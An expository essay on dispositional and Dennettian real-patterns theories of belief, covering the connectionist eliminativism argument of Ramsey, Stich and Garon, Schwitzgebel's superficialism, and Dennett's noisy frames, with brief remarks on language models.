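# Dispositional and real-patterns accounts of belief, and why they treat network architecture as irrelevant

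## The argument that neural networks leave no room for beliefs

Dispositional and real-patterns accounts are theories in the philosophy of mind about what it takes to believe something. A dispositionalist holds that to believe it is raining is to be disposed to act and react as people with that belief do, such as by reaching for an umbrella, answering yes when asked if it is raining, and feeling surprise at a dry pavement. On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's real-patterns account, someone believes it is raining if ascribing that belief, together with others, captures a regularity in the person's behavior and so lets observers predict it. Neither account mentions how a brain stores information, whereas their main rival, representationalism, holds that to have a belief is to have an inner representation with the right content and the right role.

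The theories disagree when someone looks inside a believer and finds nothing that resembles a belief. The most widely debated version of this case comes from *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, where Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if neural networks of a certain kind turn out to be the right model of human memory, there are no beliefs.

### Folk psychology and how it might fail

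A belief is one kind of propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a claim. Different attitudes can be directed at the same claim. For example, one can believe that it is hot outside or want it to be hot outside (Chalmers, 2025, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*). Folk psychology is the everyday practice of using such states to explain and predict what people do, as when we say that Alice went to her office because she wanted to send some e-mail and believed she could do it there.

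Eliminativism is the view that beliefs and desires, as everyday thought conceives them, do not exist. The classic statement is Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), which argues that folk psychology is a theory, that it is radically false, and that a completed neuroscience will displace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* lists the early reasons for this view, which are that folk psychology does not explain dreaming, mental illness or learning, and that other folk theories, such as folk physics and folk biology, turned out to be badly wrong. These reasons are fairly weak, because folk psychology predicts people well, and a theory can be right about what it covers while leaving a great deal unexplained.

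A false theory may still be about real things. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but nobody concludes that the planets he described did not exist. Physicists did stop believing in caloric, the fluid once used to explain heat, because nothing in the later theory was enough like it. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates the two kinds of case and that the verdict is a judgement call. Stich, one of those colleagues, later doubted that any principled line exists, which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a problem both for those who think beliefs exist and for those who deny it. To argue that beliefs are like caloric, Ramsey and colleagues therefore needed a definite statement of what beliefs are supposed to be and a model of memory that contains nothing of that sort.

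Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that the ordinary idea of belief involves propositional modularity, the claim that attitudes are separate inner states, each with its own content, which can act as causes one at a time. They support this with examples of how people ordinarily talk. Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and he has forgotten nothing else. Everyone can make sense of this, so people must think of beliefs as things one can lose one at a time. Suppose also that Alice had two desires that could each have taken her to the office, one of them to talk to her research assistant. People assume that there is a fact about which desire took her there. They assume the same about the beliefs behind an inference, as when Inspector Clouseau has two separate grounds for thinking that the butler lied.

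Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that "one at a time" is too strong, because someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something. She lets the claim stand with that correction, which makes little difference to the argument.

### Two small networks

These networks consist of simple units joined by connections. Each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of the units that feed into it. Each connection has a strength, its weight, and many units have a bias, a constant added to the weighted sum of the unit's inputs. A learning procedure adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are right, so whatever the network has learned lies in those numbers.

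Ramsey and colleagues built a very small neural network, Network A, with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They coded sixteen sentences as strings of ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the feature. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Cats have fins". An output near 1 meant "true" and an output near 0 meant "false". They trained the network until every true sentence scored above 0.9 and every false one below 0.1. The network then also gave correct outputs for some sentences outside the training set, with a high output for "Cats have legs" and a low one for "Cats have scales".

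No part of Network A holds the information that dogs have fur. The strings that encode dogs, cats and fish all begin with two ones, so the first two input units are on for every sentence, and the weights leading out of them help to produce every answer. Most of the other weights also serve several sentences. In a semantic network, an older kind of memory model in which each stored proposition has its own node, one can delete a single proposition without affecting the rest, and one can ask whether a particular search reached the node for "Cats have paws". Ramsey and colleagues hold that such questions make no sense for Network A.

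Network B had the same design and was trained on the same sentences plus one more true one, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the new sentence. The three also conclude from this that networks storing the information that dogs have fur are "a chaotically disjunctive set", with nothing in common in their weights and biases that could support lawlike generalisations. In folk psychology, by contrast, people who believe that dogs have fur form a genuine kind, about which one can state such generalisations.

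The comparison shows less than it seems to, because training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen sentences would probably differ all over as well. The coding also allows a much smaller change. Two of the input units are off for all sixteen original sentences and on for "Fish have eggs". An input unit at zero passes nothing on, so one could teach Network A the new sentence by adjusting only the weights that lead out of those two units, without changing its answers to the other sixteen. (Its answer to "Dogs have eggs" would probably shift, so even this is not quite a single belief.) Egan cites work by Forster and Saidel on another simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. These examples suggest that a network can store information in a distributed way and still learn one thing at a time. They don't restore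 a separate inner cause for each belief, since the new sentence would still run through the same hidden units as all the others.

### The argument and its premises

The philosopher Tim van Gelder set the reasoning out in a form that shows where one might resist it. Slightly reworded from van Gelder (1993), in *Not The Mind's New Science?*, it runs:

1. Beliefs, as ordinary people understand them, are functionally discrete inner states with content that help to cause behaviour.
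2. Networks of a certain kind contain no such states.
3. Networks of that kind correctly describe the human cognitive architecture.
4. Therefore beliefs, as ordinary people understand them, do not exist.

The "certain kind" in the second premise has three features. Information is spread across the whole network, the hidden units do not represent anything in particular, and the modeller offers the network as a theory of cognition itself. The third feature matters because a network might merely implement an older psychological model, as circuits implement a program, and discrete beliefs could then exist at the level of that model.

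Ramsey and colleagues defend only the conditional claim that if such networks are the right model of memory, eliminativism about the propositional attitudes is right too. They do not assert the third premise. In 1990 they thought it too early to say how the networks would fare, and they expected some critics of connectionism to welcome the conditional and argue that, since beliefs obviously exist, the networks must be the wrong model. Nor does it help to object that Networks A and B are toys, because the conditional would stand even if nothing like them could ever model human memory.

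The second premise could be false, since the networks may store propositions separately in some way that casual inspection misses. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out and that such a finding would seriously undermine their case. But they reject the idea that a belief is the pattern of activation across the hidden units when a sentence comes in. That pattern lasts only while the sentence is at the input, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials and hardly ever think of it. They also reject the idea that a belief is the network's standing disposition to produce the pattern, arguing that such dispositions are not separable causes.

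Researchers have since looked inside much larger networks, with mixed results. Chalmers describes work by Meng and colleagues, who traced a language model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" largely to activations in a middle layer. Altering that layer can make the model put the tower in Rome and advise a visitor to fly there to see it. This looks like a belief stored in a particular place, but the change is fragile, since the altered model does not bring up the Eiffel Tower when a prompt starts from Rome and asks for its tower. A defense of belief that relies on finding discrete states therefore depends on research that is still unsettled and may not support it.

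### Rejecting the first premise

Dispositionalists and Dennett do not have to wait, because they deny that a belief is a discrete inner part. They can grant the second and third premises in full and still reject the conclusion. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, holds that actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience settle what someone believes, along with passing cognitive states that he would ultimately explain in the same terms. A believer may well contain representations, and some architecture must produce its behaviour, but on this view the details of that deep architecture are not what makes it a believer.

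Dennett reaches the same conclusion in *Real Patterns* (1991) by considering prediction. He disagrees with Jerry Fodor, the leading defender of the idea that the brain contains sentence-like representations. Fodor thinks the pattern people find in one another's behaviour is real only if the brain's structures show the same pattern more cleanly. Dennett sees no reason to require this, because orderly behaviour can come from many small processes that each lack that order, much as a bird's wing conforms to principles of aerodynamics that appear nowhere in the bird. In *Two Contrasts* (1991), a commentary on Ramsey, Stich and Garon among others, Dennett also doubts that folk psychology is a theory. He calls it a craft, and says that people can hold false theories about a craft they practise well. Propositional modularity might be one such false theory.

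Van Gelder replies that if the networks are right and contain no discrete beliefs, that is much better evidence against a philosophical opinion about what beliefs are than evidence that nobody has any. He complains that Ramsey and colleagues use armchair analysis to decide what beliefs are and leave science only to report whether anything fits. The complaint is fair, though his own position depends on the science more than Schwitzgebel's does. Van Gelder would take the networks as evidence that beliefs are not inner parts, whereas a dispositionalist would not take them as evidence either way.

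Egan also defends beliefs, but without going this far. She keeps them as inner causes and denies only that folk psychology has any view about how the brain realises them. She notes that children can ascribe beliefs competently by the age of six or seven, yet show no sign of having opinions about cognitive architecture. This is evidence against the most demanding reading of the first premise, so it helps the dispositionalist up to a point. But she thinks ordinary people plainly do treat beliefs as inner causes. If she is right, dispositionalists and Dennett either are revising the everyday notion or owe some other account of how beliefs cause things.

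A dispositionalist who rejects the premise would presumably still agree with Ramsey and colleagues that Network A believes nothing, but because it does so little, not because it lacks the right parts. Its only tendency that bears on dogs and fur is to give a high output when it receives a certain string. A person who believes that dogs have fur will also expect hair on the sofa and look twice at a bald dog. Defenders of both accounts would have to say that there were no beliefs if people's conduct had no stable profile and no usable pattern.

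### Language models in brief

Much of the present interest in these accounts comes from language models, which are neural networks far larger than Network A. Murray Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) explains that such a model is, strictly speaking, a function. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Training sets the weights that define this function, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. To produce text, a program usually picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so the same question can get different answers.

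The context window is the text that the model can take in at one time. It holds the user's messages, any instructions from the company that runs the service, and the model's earlier output. Text outside the window has no effect on what the model writes next. An instance is one run of the model, made up of its fixed weights and the text of one conversation. Thousands of instances can run at once on the same weights without sharing any text.

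Chalmers suggests that in a neural network the weights would encode standing attitudes, the ones a person has even when asleep, and the activations would encode those active at the moment. The context window complicates this division. An early complaint about Networks A and B was that Henry can learn from a single remark that the keys are in the refrigerator, while a network would need retraining. A language model does not need retraining to do this. An instance that is told where the keys are will answer accordingly for as long as the remark stays in its context window, while the weights do not change and every other instance answers as before.

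## Belief as a profile of dispositions

The dispositional account of belief goes back to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Sugar has a tendency to dissolve in water, even while it is dry. Ryle thought that a belief was also a disposition, but one that can show itself in many different ways. A skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so and agree when others say so, but will also skate warily, shudder, picture accidents and warn other people.

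Philosophers usually count Ryle as a behaviourist, someone who holds that statements about the mind are really statements about what people do or would do. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) recounts the objections that made this view unpopular. Roderick Chisholm pointed out that what a belief disposes someone to do depends on their desires and other beliefs. Geronimo may believe that his aunt's train arrives in twenty-five minutes, but he is disposed to go to the station only if he wants to meet her and has some idea how to get there. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that have beliefs and desires about the weather but are constitutionally unable to act on them.

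Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, complains that philosophers mistook the failure of behaviourism for the failure of dispositionalism. Dispositionalism need not be limited to behaviour, and perhaps Ryle's version wasn't. His skater shudders and imagines things, and elsewhere he mentions tunes that run silently through someone's head. Schwitzgebel counts Ryle, "perhaps a bit optimistically", as the first advocate of his own view, though a wavering one. On this view, tendencies to think and feel count as fully as tendencies to act.

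### Beer in the fridge

Schwitzgebel's standard example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. People associate a large cluster of dispositions with this belief, and that cluster is its dispositional profile (he usually calls it a stereotype). Suppose that Joe has the belief. His dispositions fall into three groups:

- Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to say and do things. Joe will say that there is beer in the fridge if someone asks, look there if he wants one, and offer one to a thirsty guest.
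- Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences. Joe will feel surprise, and not just show it, if he opens the fridge and finds no beer.
- Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter other mental states that conscious experience doesn't fully capture. Joe is ready to conclude that there is beer in the house.

Some dispositions are mixtures, such as the tendency to search the fridge anxiously when the beer seems to have run out.

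The list of dispositions in a profile has no end, and nobody has to have drawn it up in advance. Presumably no one has ever considered how someone who believes that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard would behave, but most people could say how that person would react when Ed picks it up. Profiles also overlap. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, notes that someone who believes that there are eight planets and someone who believes that the number of planets is one less than nine would both look for the missing planet on a chart that showed seven. If beliefs are stored items, there should be a fact about which of these a person has stored and which she merely works out when needed. A dispositionalist doesn't need this distinction. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel counts the need to draw it among the main problems for his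 rivals.

To believe something is to match the dispositional profile for that belief "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even a feeling of sincere agreement is not enough, because people sometimes agree with sentences they don't understand.

### Other things being equal

Joe might believe that there is beer in the fridge but, being stingy, tell his guest that he has none. Schwitzgebel says that the dispositions hold only other things being equal, as many ordinary generalisations do. Traffic in Los Angeles slows down at five o'clock on weekdays, for example, but not on a holiday or after a freak snowstorm. When such a condition keeps a disposition from showing, it excuses the believer, and the lapse doesn't count against the belief. If speaking would set off a bomb, Joe's silence is no evidence that he thinks the fridge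 is empty.

There has to be some limit on excuses, or one could ascribe any belief to anyone. If Joe sincerely says that he has no beer, understands the question and is under no outside pressure, he probably doesn't believe that he has any. Schwitzgebel offers no rule for separating excused lapses from real ones, and he doubts that anyone will find one. He suggests considering how much of the rest of the profile is likely to fail too, and how much the circumstances in which it fails matter. Stingy Joe still thinks to himself that there is beer in the fridge, and he will presumably fetch one when the guest has left. Other cases are unclear, such as when Joe knows that the fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't know that Budweiser is a beer.

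### Defining the terms together

Cognitive dispositions seem to make the account circular. Part of believing that there is beer in the fridge is being disposed to believe that there is beer in the house, so the definition of one belief mentions another, whose definition mentions others. Schwitzgebel (2002) did not see this as a problem, because he wanted to say when one can properly ascribe a particular belief to a particular person, and one can do that while taking the person's other beliefs for granted. The circularity matters only to someone who hopes to replace all talk of belief with talk of something else.

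His later defence of superficialism, the view that readily observed facts and not deep architecture settle what someone believes, includes a way out of the circle. Schwitzgebel appeals to a method named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which David Lewis applied to the mind in 1972. One begins by writing a single long statement of how cognitive states lead to behaviour, to experience and to each other. Call it T(b₁, …, bₙ), where b₁ to bₙ are the names of all the cognitive states, and the other words concern only behaviour, experience and circumstances. One then replaces every name with a variable. If b₁ was "the belief that there is beer in the fridge", a person has that belief when

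there are states x₁, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, and the person is in x₁.

The definition no longer contains any cognitive terms. A toy version needs only two states. State x₁ disposes people to go to the fridge when they feel like a beer. It also disposes them to enter x₂, which disposes them to answer yes when asked if there is beer in the house. This identifies both states by their place in the network without calling either a belief.

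Nobody has written T, and nobody could finish it because profiles are open-ended, so the claim is about what is possible in principle. Lewis used the method to pick out inner states by their causes and effects. If the variables had to stand for separate inner parts, a brain without such parts would have no beliefs, which would undo the dispositionalist's answer to Ramsey, Stich and Garon. Schwitzgebel instead treats the cognitive terms as placeholders, to be spelled out as further dispositions. On that reading, x₁ is a condition of the whole person, and no part of the brain needs to correspond to it.

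### In-between belief

A person can have only some of the dispositions in a profile. The more of them she has, and the more central they are, the more apt it is to say that she has the belief. How close a match we require depends on why we want to know. A child may have read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but have no idea whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. For a quiz on dates, we can say that the child believes they landed there in 1620, but for other purposes we might hesitate to say so.

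Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* gives the best-known example. Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling and defends it sincerely. But on the first day of class the black students never look bright to her. A good comment from one of them surprises her more than the same comment from a white student would, and her bias affects her grading. Schwitzgebel argues that she is in between believing and not believing that the races are intellectually equal. On his view, once we have described the respects in which she thinks and reacts as an egalitarian and those in which she does not, there is no further fact about what she believes.

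Juliet is fully confident in equality when she argues for it, but at other times she reacts like someone who rejects it. This is different from being unsure, such as being 60 per cent confident in equality.

Other philosophers have wanted a more definite answer. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that Juliet believes what she judges on reflection, because belief responds to evidence and mere habit does not. Schwitzgebel replies that habits often do respond to evidence (people who start parking in a new lot soon walk the right way without thinking), while considered judgements about politically charged matters often don't. David Hunter holds that Juliet believes what her conduct suggests, but this leaves out which side she would take in an argument and how she weighs the evidence. Darrell Rowbottom proposes that such people switch from one belief to the other as their situation changes,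 but it is then hard to say what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn. She can also have both reactions at once, as when she undervalues a black student's essay on equality while agreeing with its conclusion. On Brie Gertler's approach, Juliet would have both beliefs, but making sense of that requires specifying in which respects she has each, which amounts to Schwitzgebel's description.

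His answer seems the most accurate of these, but it is a weaker argument for dispositionalism than he originally suggested. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, show that representationalists can describe such cases too. Someone who can pick an old friend's name from a list but can't recall it unaided may still have the name stored but have trouble retrieving it. For a version of Juliet's case about beauty, they propose that she has a conscious belief in tension with information that only her unconscious processes can use. These proposals might explain why a person's dispositions split, while dispositionalism only describes the split. Moore and Botterill also accept that there may be no clear answer to what the person really believes. Schwitzgebel had already conceded in his paper on Juliet that representationalism leaves room for in-between cases,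 and that only the metaphor of sentences in a "belief box" suggests otherwise.

### Where architecture drops out

The two theories differ on which facts make someone a believer. Schwitzgebel calls an account deep if it identifies a property with whatever produces the surface pattern, and superficial if it identifies the property with the pattern itself. If an exact copy of a cat came together by chance, it would count as a cat on a superficial account but not on one that requires the right evolutionary history. For belief, he counts all three kinds of disposition as part of the surface, and brain states and low-level functional organisation as beneath it.

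On a dispositional account, architecture matters only because it produces a person's dispositions and keeps them steady across situations. Two people with the same dispositions therefore have the same beliefs, even if their brains produce those dispositions in quite different ways. Internal facts can still be evidence of which dispositions a person has or will have, as when a brain scan suggests that someone's memory is about to fail. Even if the same few hidden units supported thousands of dispositional profiles at once, we could still ascribe beliefs one at a time, much as we can call a person both punctual and generous without expecting to find a separate part for each trait.

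In his blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel allows that a stored sentence might cause Joe's behavior, but he asks representationalists what they mean by "stored". If a representation counts as stored whenever the person has the right dispositions, they are dispositionalists under another name. If they are making a more specific claim about how the brain works, they are taking a larger empirical risk, and he bets that they are wrong.

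He doesn't always treat architecture as irrelevant to which theory we should hold. In an earlier post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists could one day point to the structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school. By 2022 he said only that such a discovery would weaken his case and might not destroy it. Finding discrete beliefs in the brain could give us a reason to use the word "belief" for them, but failing to find any would not be an argument for eliminativism.

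### Aliens, schmelief and extraverts

Schwitzgebel uses two imagined cases to argue that dispositions decide what someone believes, whatever their internal structure. In the first, an alien called Alpha-1 says that there is beer in the fridge, goes there when it wants one, is surprised if there is none, and has the rest of the profile too. We know nothing about its internal workings. He thinks the profile is enough for us to regard Alpha-1 as believing that there is beer in the fridge, whatever we might later find inside the alien. In the reverse case, a future scanner finds a sentence meaning "Giraffes are born six feet tall" in Andi's brain, just where a representationalist would look for beliefs. But Andi would guess three feet at most, and she would be astonished if a zookeeper told her the true figure. It seems wrong to say that she believed all along that giraffes are born six feet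 tall.

Andi's case is the more persuasive, though a representationalist may doubt that it is possible. On some theories, a mental sentence counts as a belief only if it tends to guide what the person says and does, so hers would not qualify. For such theories, Schwitzgebel proposes finding the widest gap between structure and dispositions that the theory allows, then asking which of the two gives the more useful classification. He expects it to be dispositions, but he has not checked this for each theory.

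The trouble with Alpha-1 is that its conduct might be excellent evidence of belief without being what belief is. Stripes and four legs help us recognise tigers, but as Moore and Botterill point out, an animal is a tiger because of an underlying nature that normally produces those features. An albino tiger is therefore still a tiger. Someone who thinks belief works the same way will call Alpha-1 a believer only provisionally. Schwitzgebel reports no survey of what people would say about Alpha-1, and he accepts that folk psychology contains conflicting ideas about belief, some of which treat beliefs as stored inner causes.

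Schwitzgebel next considers which strand we should keep. Suppose we reserved "belief" for people with ordinary interiors and said that people with the same dispositions but an unusual interior have "schmeliefs". Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. Neither would wear them, and both would think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. We would want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and Schwitzgebel suggests "lululieve". We would use that word most of the time, since we seldom know anything about the interiors of people we meet. He concludes that this is what we meant by "believe" all along, or should have meant.

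The claim that "belief" should have meant a dispositional profile is easier to defend than the claim that it did mean one. People kept the word "jade" when it turned out to cover two different minerals, but they don't count fool's gold as gold. So even if a word for things with the same surface features is useful, that doesn't settle what an existing word refers to. A commenter on the 2022 post objected that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who defend representationalism on the basis of cognitive science, care about something else when they study belief. Schwitzgebel agreed that this is a choice of terminology, to be made on practical grounds, and wished that they would call their subject something other than belief. The argument works as a reply to eliminativism without the stronger claim about what "belief" did mean. If "belief" does mean a discrete inner state and the brain contains none, people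 still lululieve everything they used to, and nearly all our reasons for caring about belief carry over to lululieving.

The last argument is a comparison with personality traits. To be extraverted is to enjoy parties, talk readily, take the lead in company and so on. Some arrangement of the brain produces these tendencies, but few people would deny that someone with all of them was extraverted just because her brain produced them in an unusual way. Schwitzgebel thinks that beliefs have the same structure, and he points to cases that could be either a belief or a trait, such as a man's belief that he is God's gift to women.

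Moore and Botterill reject the comparison. They argue that greed and a short temper show themselves in definite ways, whereas a belief doesn't incline people to do anything in particular until it combines with other states. Socrates believed that the cup held hemlock and drank from it. Someone who believes that it is 6:30 in the morning may leap out of bed or go back to sleep. They think the beer example works only because most people share certain tastes and customs, and a person who abhors alcohol might throw the beer out. They also think the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has almost no profile beyond a tendency to give the right answer in a quiz.

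This last claim goes too far. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will also be surprised by a plaque in Paris that marks the room where he died, and will conclude that he did not die in France. Neither reaction depends much on what she wants, though both depend on her other beliefs. The general point is harder to answer, and Owens, himself a dispositionalist, makes a similar one. A single man who believes that Jill is single may ask her to dinner. The invitation is some evidence that he has the belief, but it is not part of a profile shared by everyone who has it. In correspondence with Owens, Schwitzgebel suggested building the conditions into the dispositions, or having smaller profiles for different types of people. Owens replies that once the conditions are built in, a person who acts as we would expect given everything else about him no longer departs from the profile,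 so he has no departure to excuse.

Owens's solution is to stop defining beliefs one at a time. Instead, we look for a whole set of beliefs, desires and traits that makes sense of all a person's dispositions together. This makes the account less simple, because it can no longer say what it is to have a single belief considered by itself. Architecture remains irrelevant, since the facts that make the whole description true are still dispositions. Moore and Botterill draw the opposite conclusion from much the same examples, that beliefs are inner states with content and that the dispositions are among their effects.

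### With or without experience

Schwitzgebel's most extreme example of a believer is a hypothetical block of solid balsa wood that would always outwardly act and react exactly like a person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. No real piece of wood could do this, but one that did would count as a believer on the purely behavioural version of superficialism. On that version, outward dispositions are necessary and sufficient for belief, and what the block feels, if anything, makes no difference.

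On Schwitzgebel's preferred version, which he calls liberal, the wooden system would also need the right experiences. It could still be made entirely of wood, since he allows for balsa-wood aliens that have feelings and mental images. If it had no experience at all, it would fall short of full belief and be an in-between case at best, because it would have one important part of the profile but lack another. A lack of behaviour counts less against belief, since an inability to act can excuse it, as it does for paralysed people and the weather watchers.

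Schwitzgebel includes experience because he thinks our interest in belief should decide what belief is, which is also why he ignores architecture. We want to know what a friend privately thinks of our clothes as well as what she will say about them. If someone recoiled from plaid dungarees but felt only delight, or experienced only the sound of a trumpet, we would hesitate to say that the person finds them hideous. When there is no experience at all, Schwitzgebel expects people's intuitions to differ, and he does not strongly object to those who count behaviour as enough. He also introduced the term belief\* for a state that has the behavioural and cognitive aspects of belief but need not involve consciousness. He thought the language models of early 2025 came close to belief\* only on matters of common knowledge.

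How much architecture matters depends on the version of dispositionalism. For a behaviourist, it matters to belief only because it supports behaviour. On the liberal version, it may also matter because of consciousness. Some theorists hold that consciousness depends on how a system works inside or what it is made of. If they are right, a system with the wrong interior would lack the phenomenal dispositions, however well it behaved. This does not help the eliminativist about human belief, because humans plainly have experiences whether or not their memories work like Network A. With a machine, however, the liberal dispositionalist may have to look inside for signs of consciousness, though not for separate beliefs.

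## Belief as a pattern that improves prediction

A dispositionalist decides whether someone has a belief by comparing the person with the profile for that belief, whereas Dennett starts from prediction. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed. This is how most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would need the physical stance if the clock were filled with liquid helium.

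Taking the intentional stance means treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The predictor works out which beliefs and desires the thing ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to pursue its goals. As a first approximation, it ought to believe every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. People have false beliefs too, but these usually arise from true ones. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool may rightly believe that he is sitting in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

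Dennett holds that any system is a believer in the full sense if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. It believes whatever the most predictive interpretation ascribes to it. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has the attitudes that best explain and predict its behaviour on the assumption that it is rational.

Dennett answers the objection that the intentional stance works on everything by pointing out that it doesn't always improve our predictions. For example, we could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit, so ascribing them gained us nothing. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

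That reply seems to make belief depend on the observer's limitations. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict the whole of Wall Street particle by particle, without treating anyone there as a believer. Dennett thinks they would still miss something. They could calculate exactly how a broker's fingers move on the telephone when he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they might not notice that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact, which researchers can measure for a language model too.

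### Six noisy frames

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett asks what makes a pattern real and not merely apparent. He begins with a case much simpler than people, six pictures printed by a computer program, which he calls frames A to F. Each has ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, the program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black squares, a pattern Dennett calls bar code, and it added random noise. The noise rates, reprinted with the paper in Bedau and Humphreys's *Emergence* (2008), were 25 per cent for A and C, 10 for B, 1 for D, 33 for E and 50 for F. The squares are almost perfect in D, while F looks like pure static.

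Dennett decides whether bar code is really there by considering how much information someone else would need to reproduce a frame exactly. One can always send a verbatim copy, which gives the colour of every dot and takes 900 bits. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than a verbatim copy. Dennett concludes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the verbatim copy, whether or not anyone can come up with it. Sending the single letter "D" would not count as a shorter description, because a general system would need a name for every possible frame, and those names would take 900 bits.

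Frame D has a much shorter description, which states the rule for bar code and then lists the few dots that break it. Dennett doesn't say how many bits this would take, but one can estimate it. The following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that a noise rate of *p* means that each dot independently has a chance *p* of being the wrong colour. The most efficient code for the exceptions then needs, on average,

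H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per dot, a quantity known as the binary entropy. At 10 per cent noise this is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152, or about 0.469 bits per dot, which comes to 422 bits for 900 dots.

| Frame | Noise | Expected exceptions | Bits to list them | Bits left for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
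| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

In frame F, listing the exceptions alone takes as many bits as the verbatim copy, so mentioning bar code only makes the description longer. In frame E, describing the pattern saves bits only if the rule takes fewer than 77 to state. Because one has to state the rule only once, that limit would rise to about 766 bits in a frame ten times as large with the same noise. Even a faint pattern can therefore shorten the description if there are enough data.

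These savings depend on a clever code. Dennett's illustration lists the exceptions by number ("dots 57, 88, ..."), and each number up to 900 takes about ten bits. The 90 exceptions in frame B would then take 900 bits, which saves nothing, and the 225 in frame A would take 2,250, even though the squares are visible in both frames. This is a good reason to ask whether a shorter description exists rather than whether anyone has found one.

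A string has a pattern if it can be described in fewer bits than it takes to copy it out, but people can easily miss the shorter description. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, compares three descriptions of the string 0110111001101110, adding the length of each rule to the number of digits it gets wrong. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 + 10 = 12 bits, repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 + 2 = 10, and copying the string out takes 16. He chooses the 10-bit description, but repeating "01101110" twice reproduces the string exactly in 8. As he notes, no procedure can compute the length of the shortest possible description in general. Failing to find a shorter description therefore does not prove that there is no pattern.

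Even frame F may contain a pattern of this hidden kind. Its noise came from a computer's random number generator, a short program whose output only looks random. Anyone with that program and its starting value could recreate the frame exactly, and for a large enough frame this would take far fewer bits than a verbatim copy. Dennett mentions that such generators aren't truly random but still treats F as a case where the pattern has gone. He is uneasy about patterns nobody could discern because he thinks of a pattern as something an observer could in principle recognise, though his definition doesn't quite capture this.

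People often don't need an exact copy of a frame. For some purposes they can describe both A and C as bar code with 25 per cent noise, and for others they can ignore the noise altogether. Dennett illustrates the choice between descriptions with two people who bet on the colour of the next dot. Jones uses bar code with the noise level of frame E, and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise, so he is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but his rule is much more complicated.

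By the calculation above, listing Brown's exceptions would take about 258 bits per frame, against 823 for Jones's. Brown's description is therefore shorter unless his rule takes over 565 bits more to state than Jones's. Dennett nevertheless counts both patterns as real. Both men make money, and Jones may make more, because his bets take less work and he can place more of them.

### Gliders and chess players

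Dennett's next example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells, each either on or off, that all update together at every tick of a clock. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is. A cell with exactly three is on at the next tick, and every other cell is off. A row of three cells that are on therefore turns into a column. The middle cell has two neighbours on and stays on, the cells just above and below it have three and turn on, and the two end cells have only one and turn off. At the next tick the column turns back into a row.

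One arrangement of five cells, called the glider, reappears after four ticks one step further along a diagonal. Strictly speaking, nothing has moved, since cells only switch on and off, but someone who thinks of the glider as an object can predict where it will be without calculating the state of any cell. Enthusiasts have also found "eaters", which can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair themselves. The rule for cells has no exceptions, but predictions about gliders and eaters hold only if nothing else interferes.

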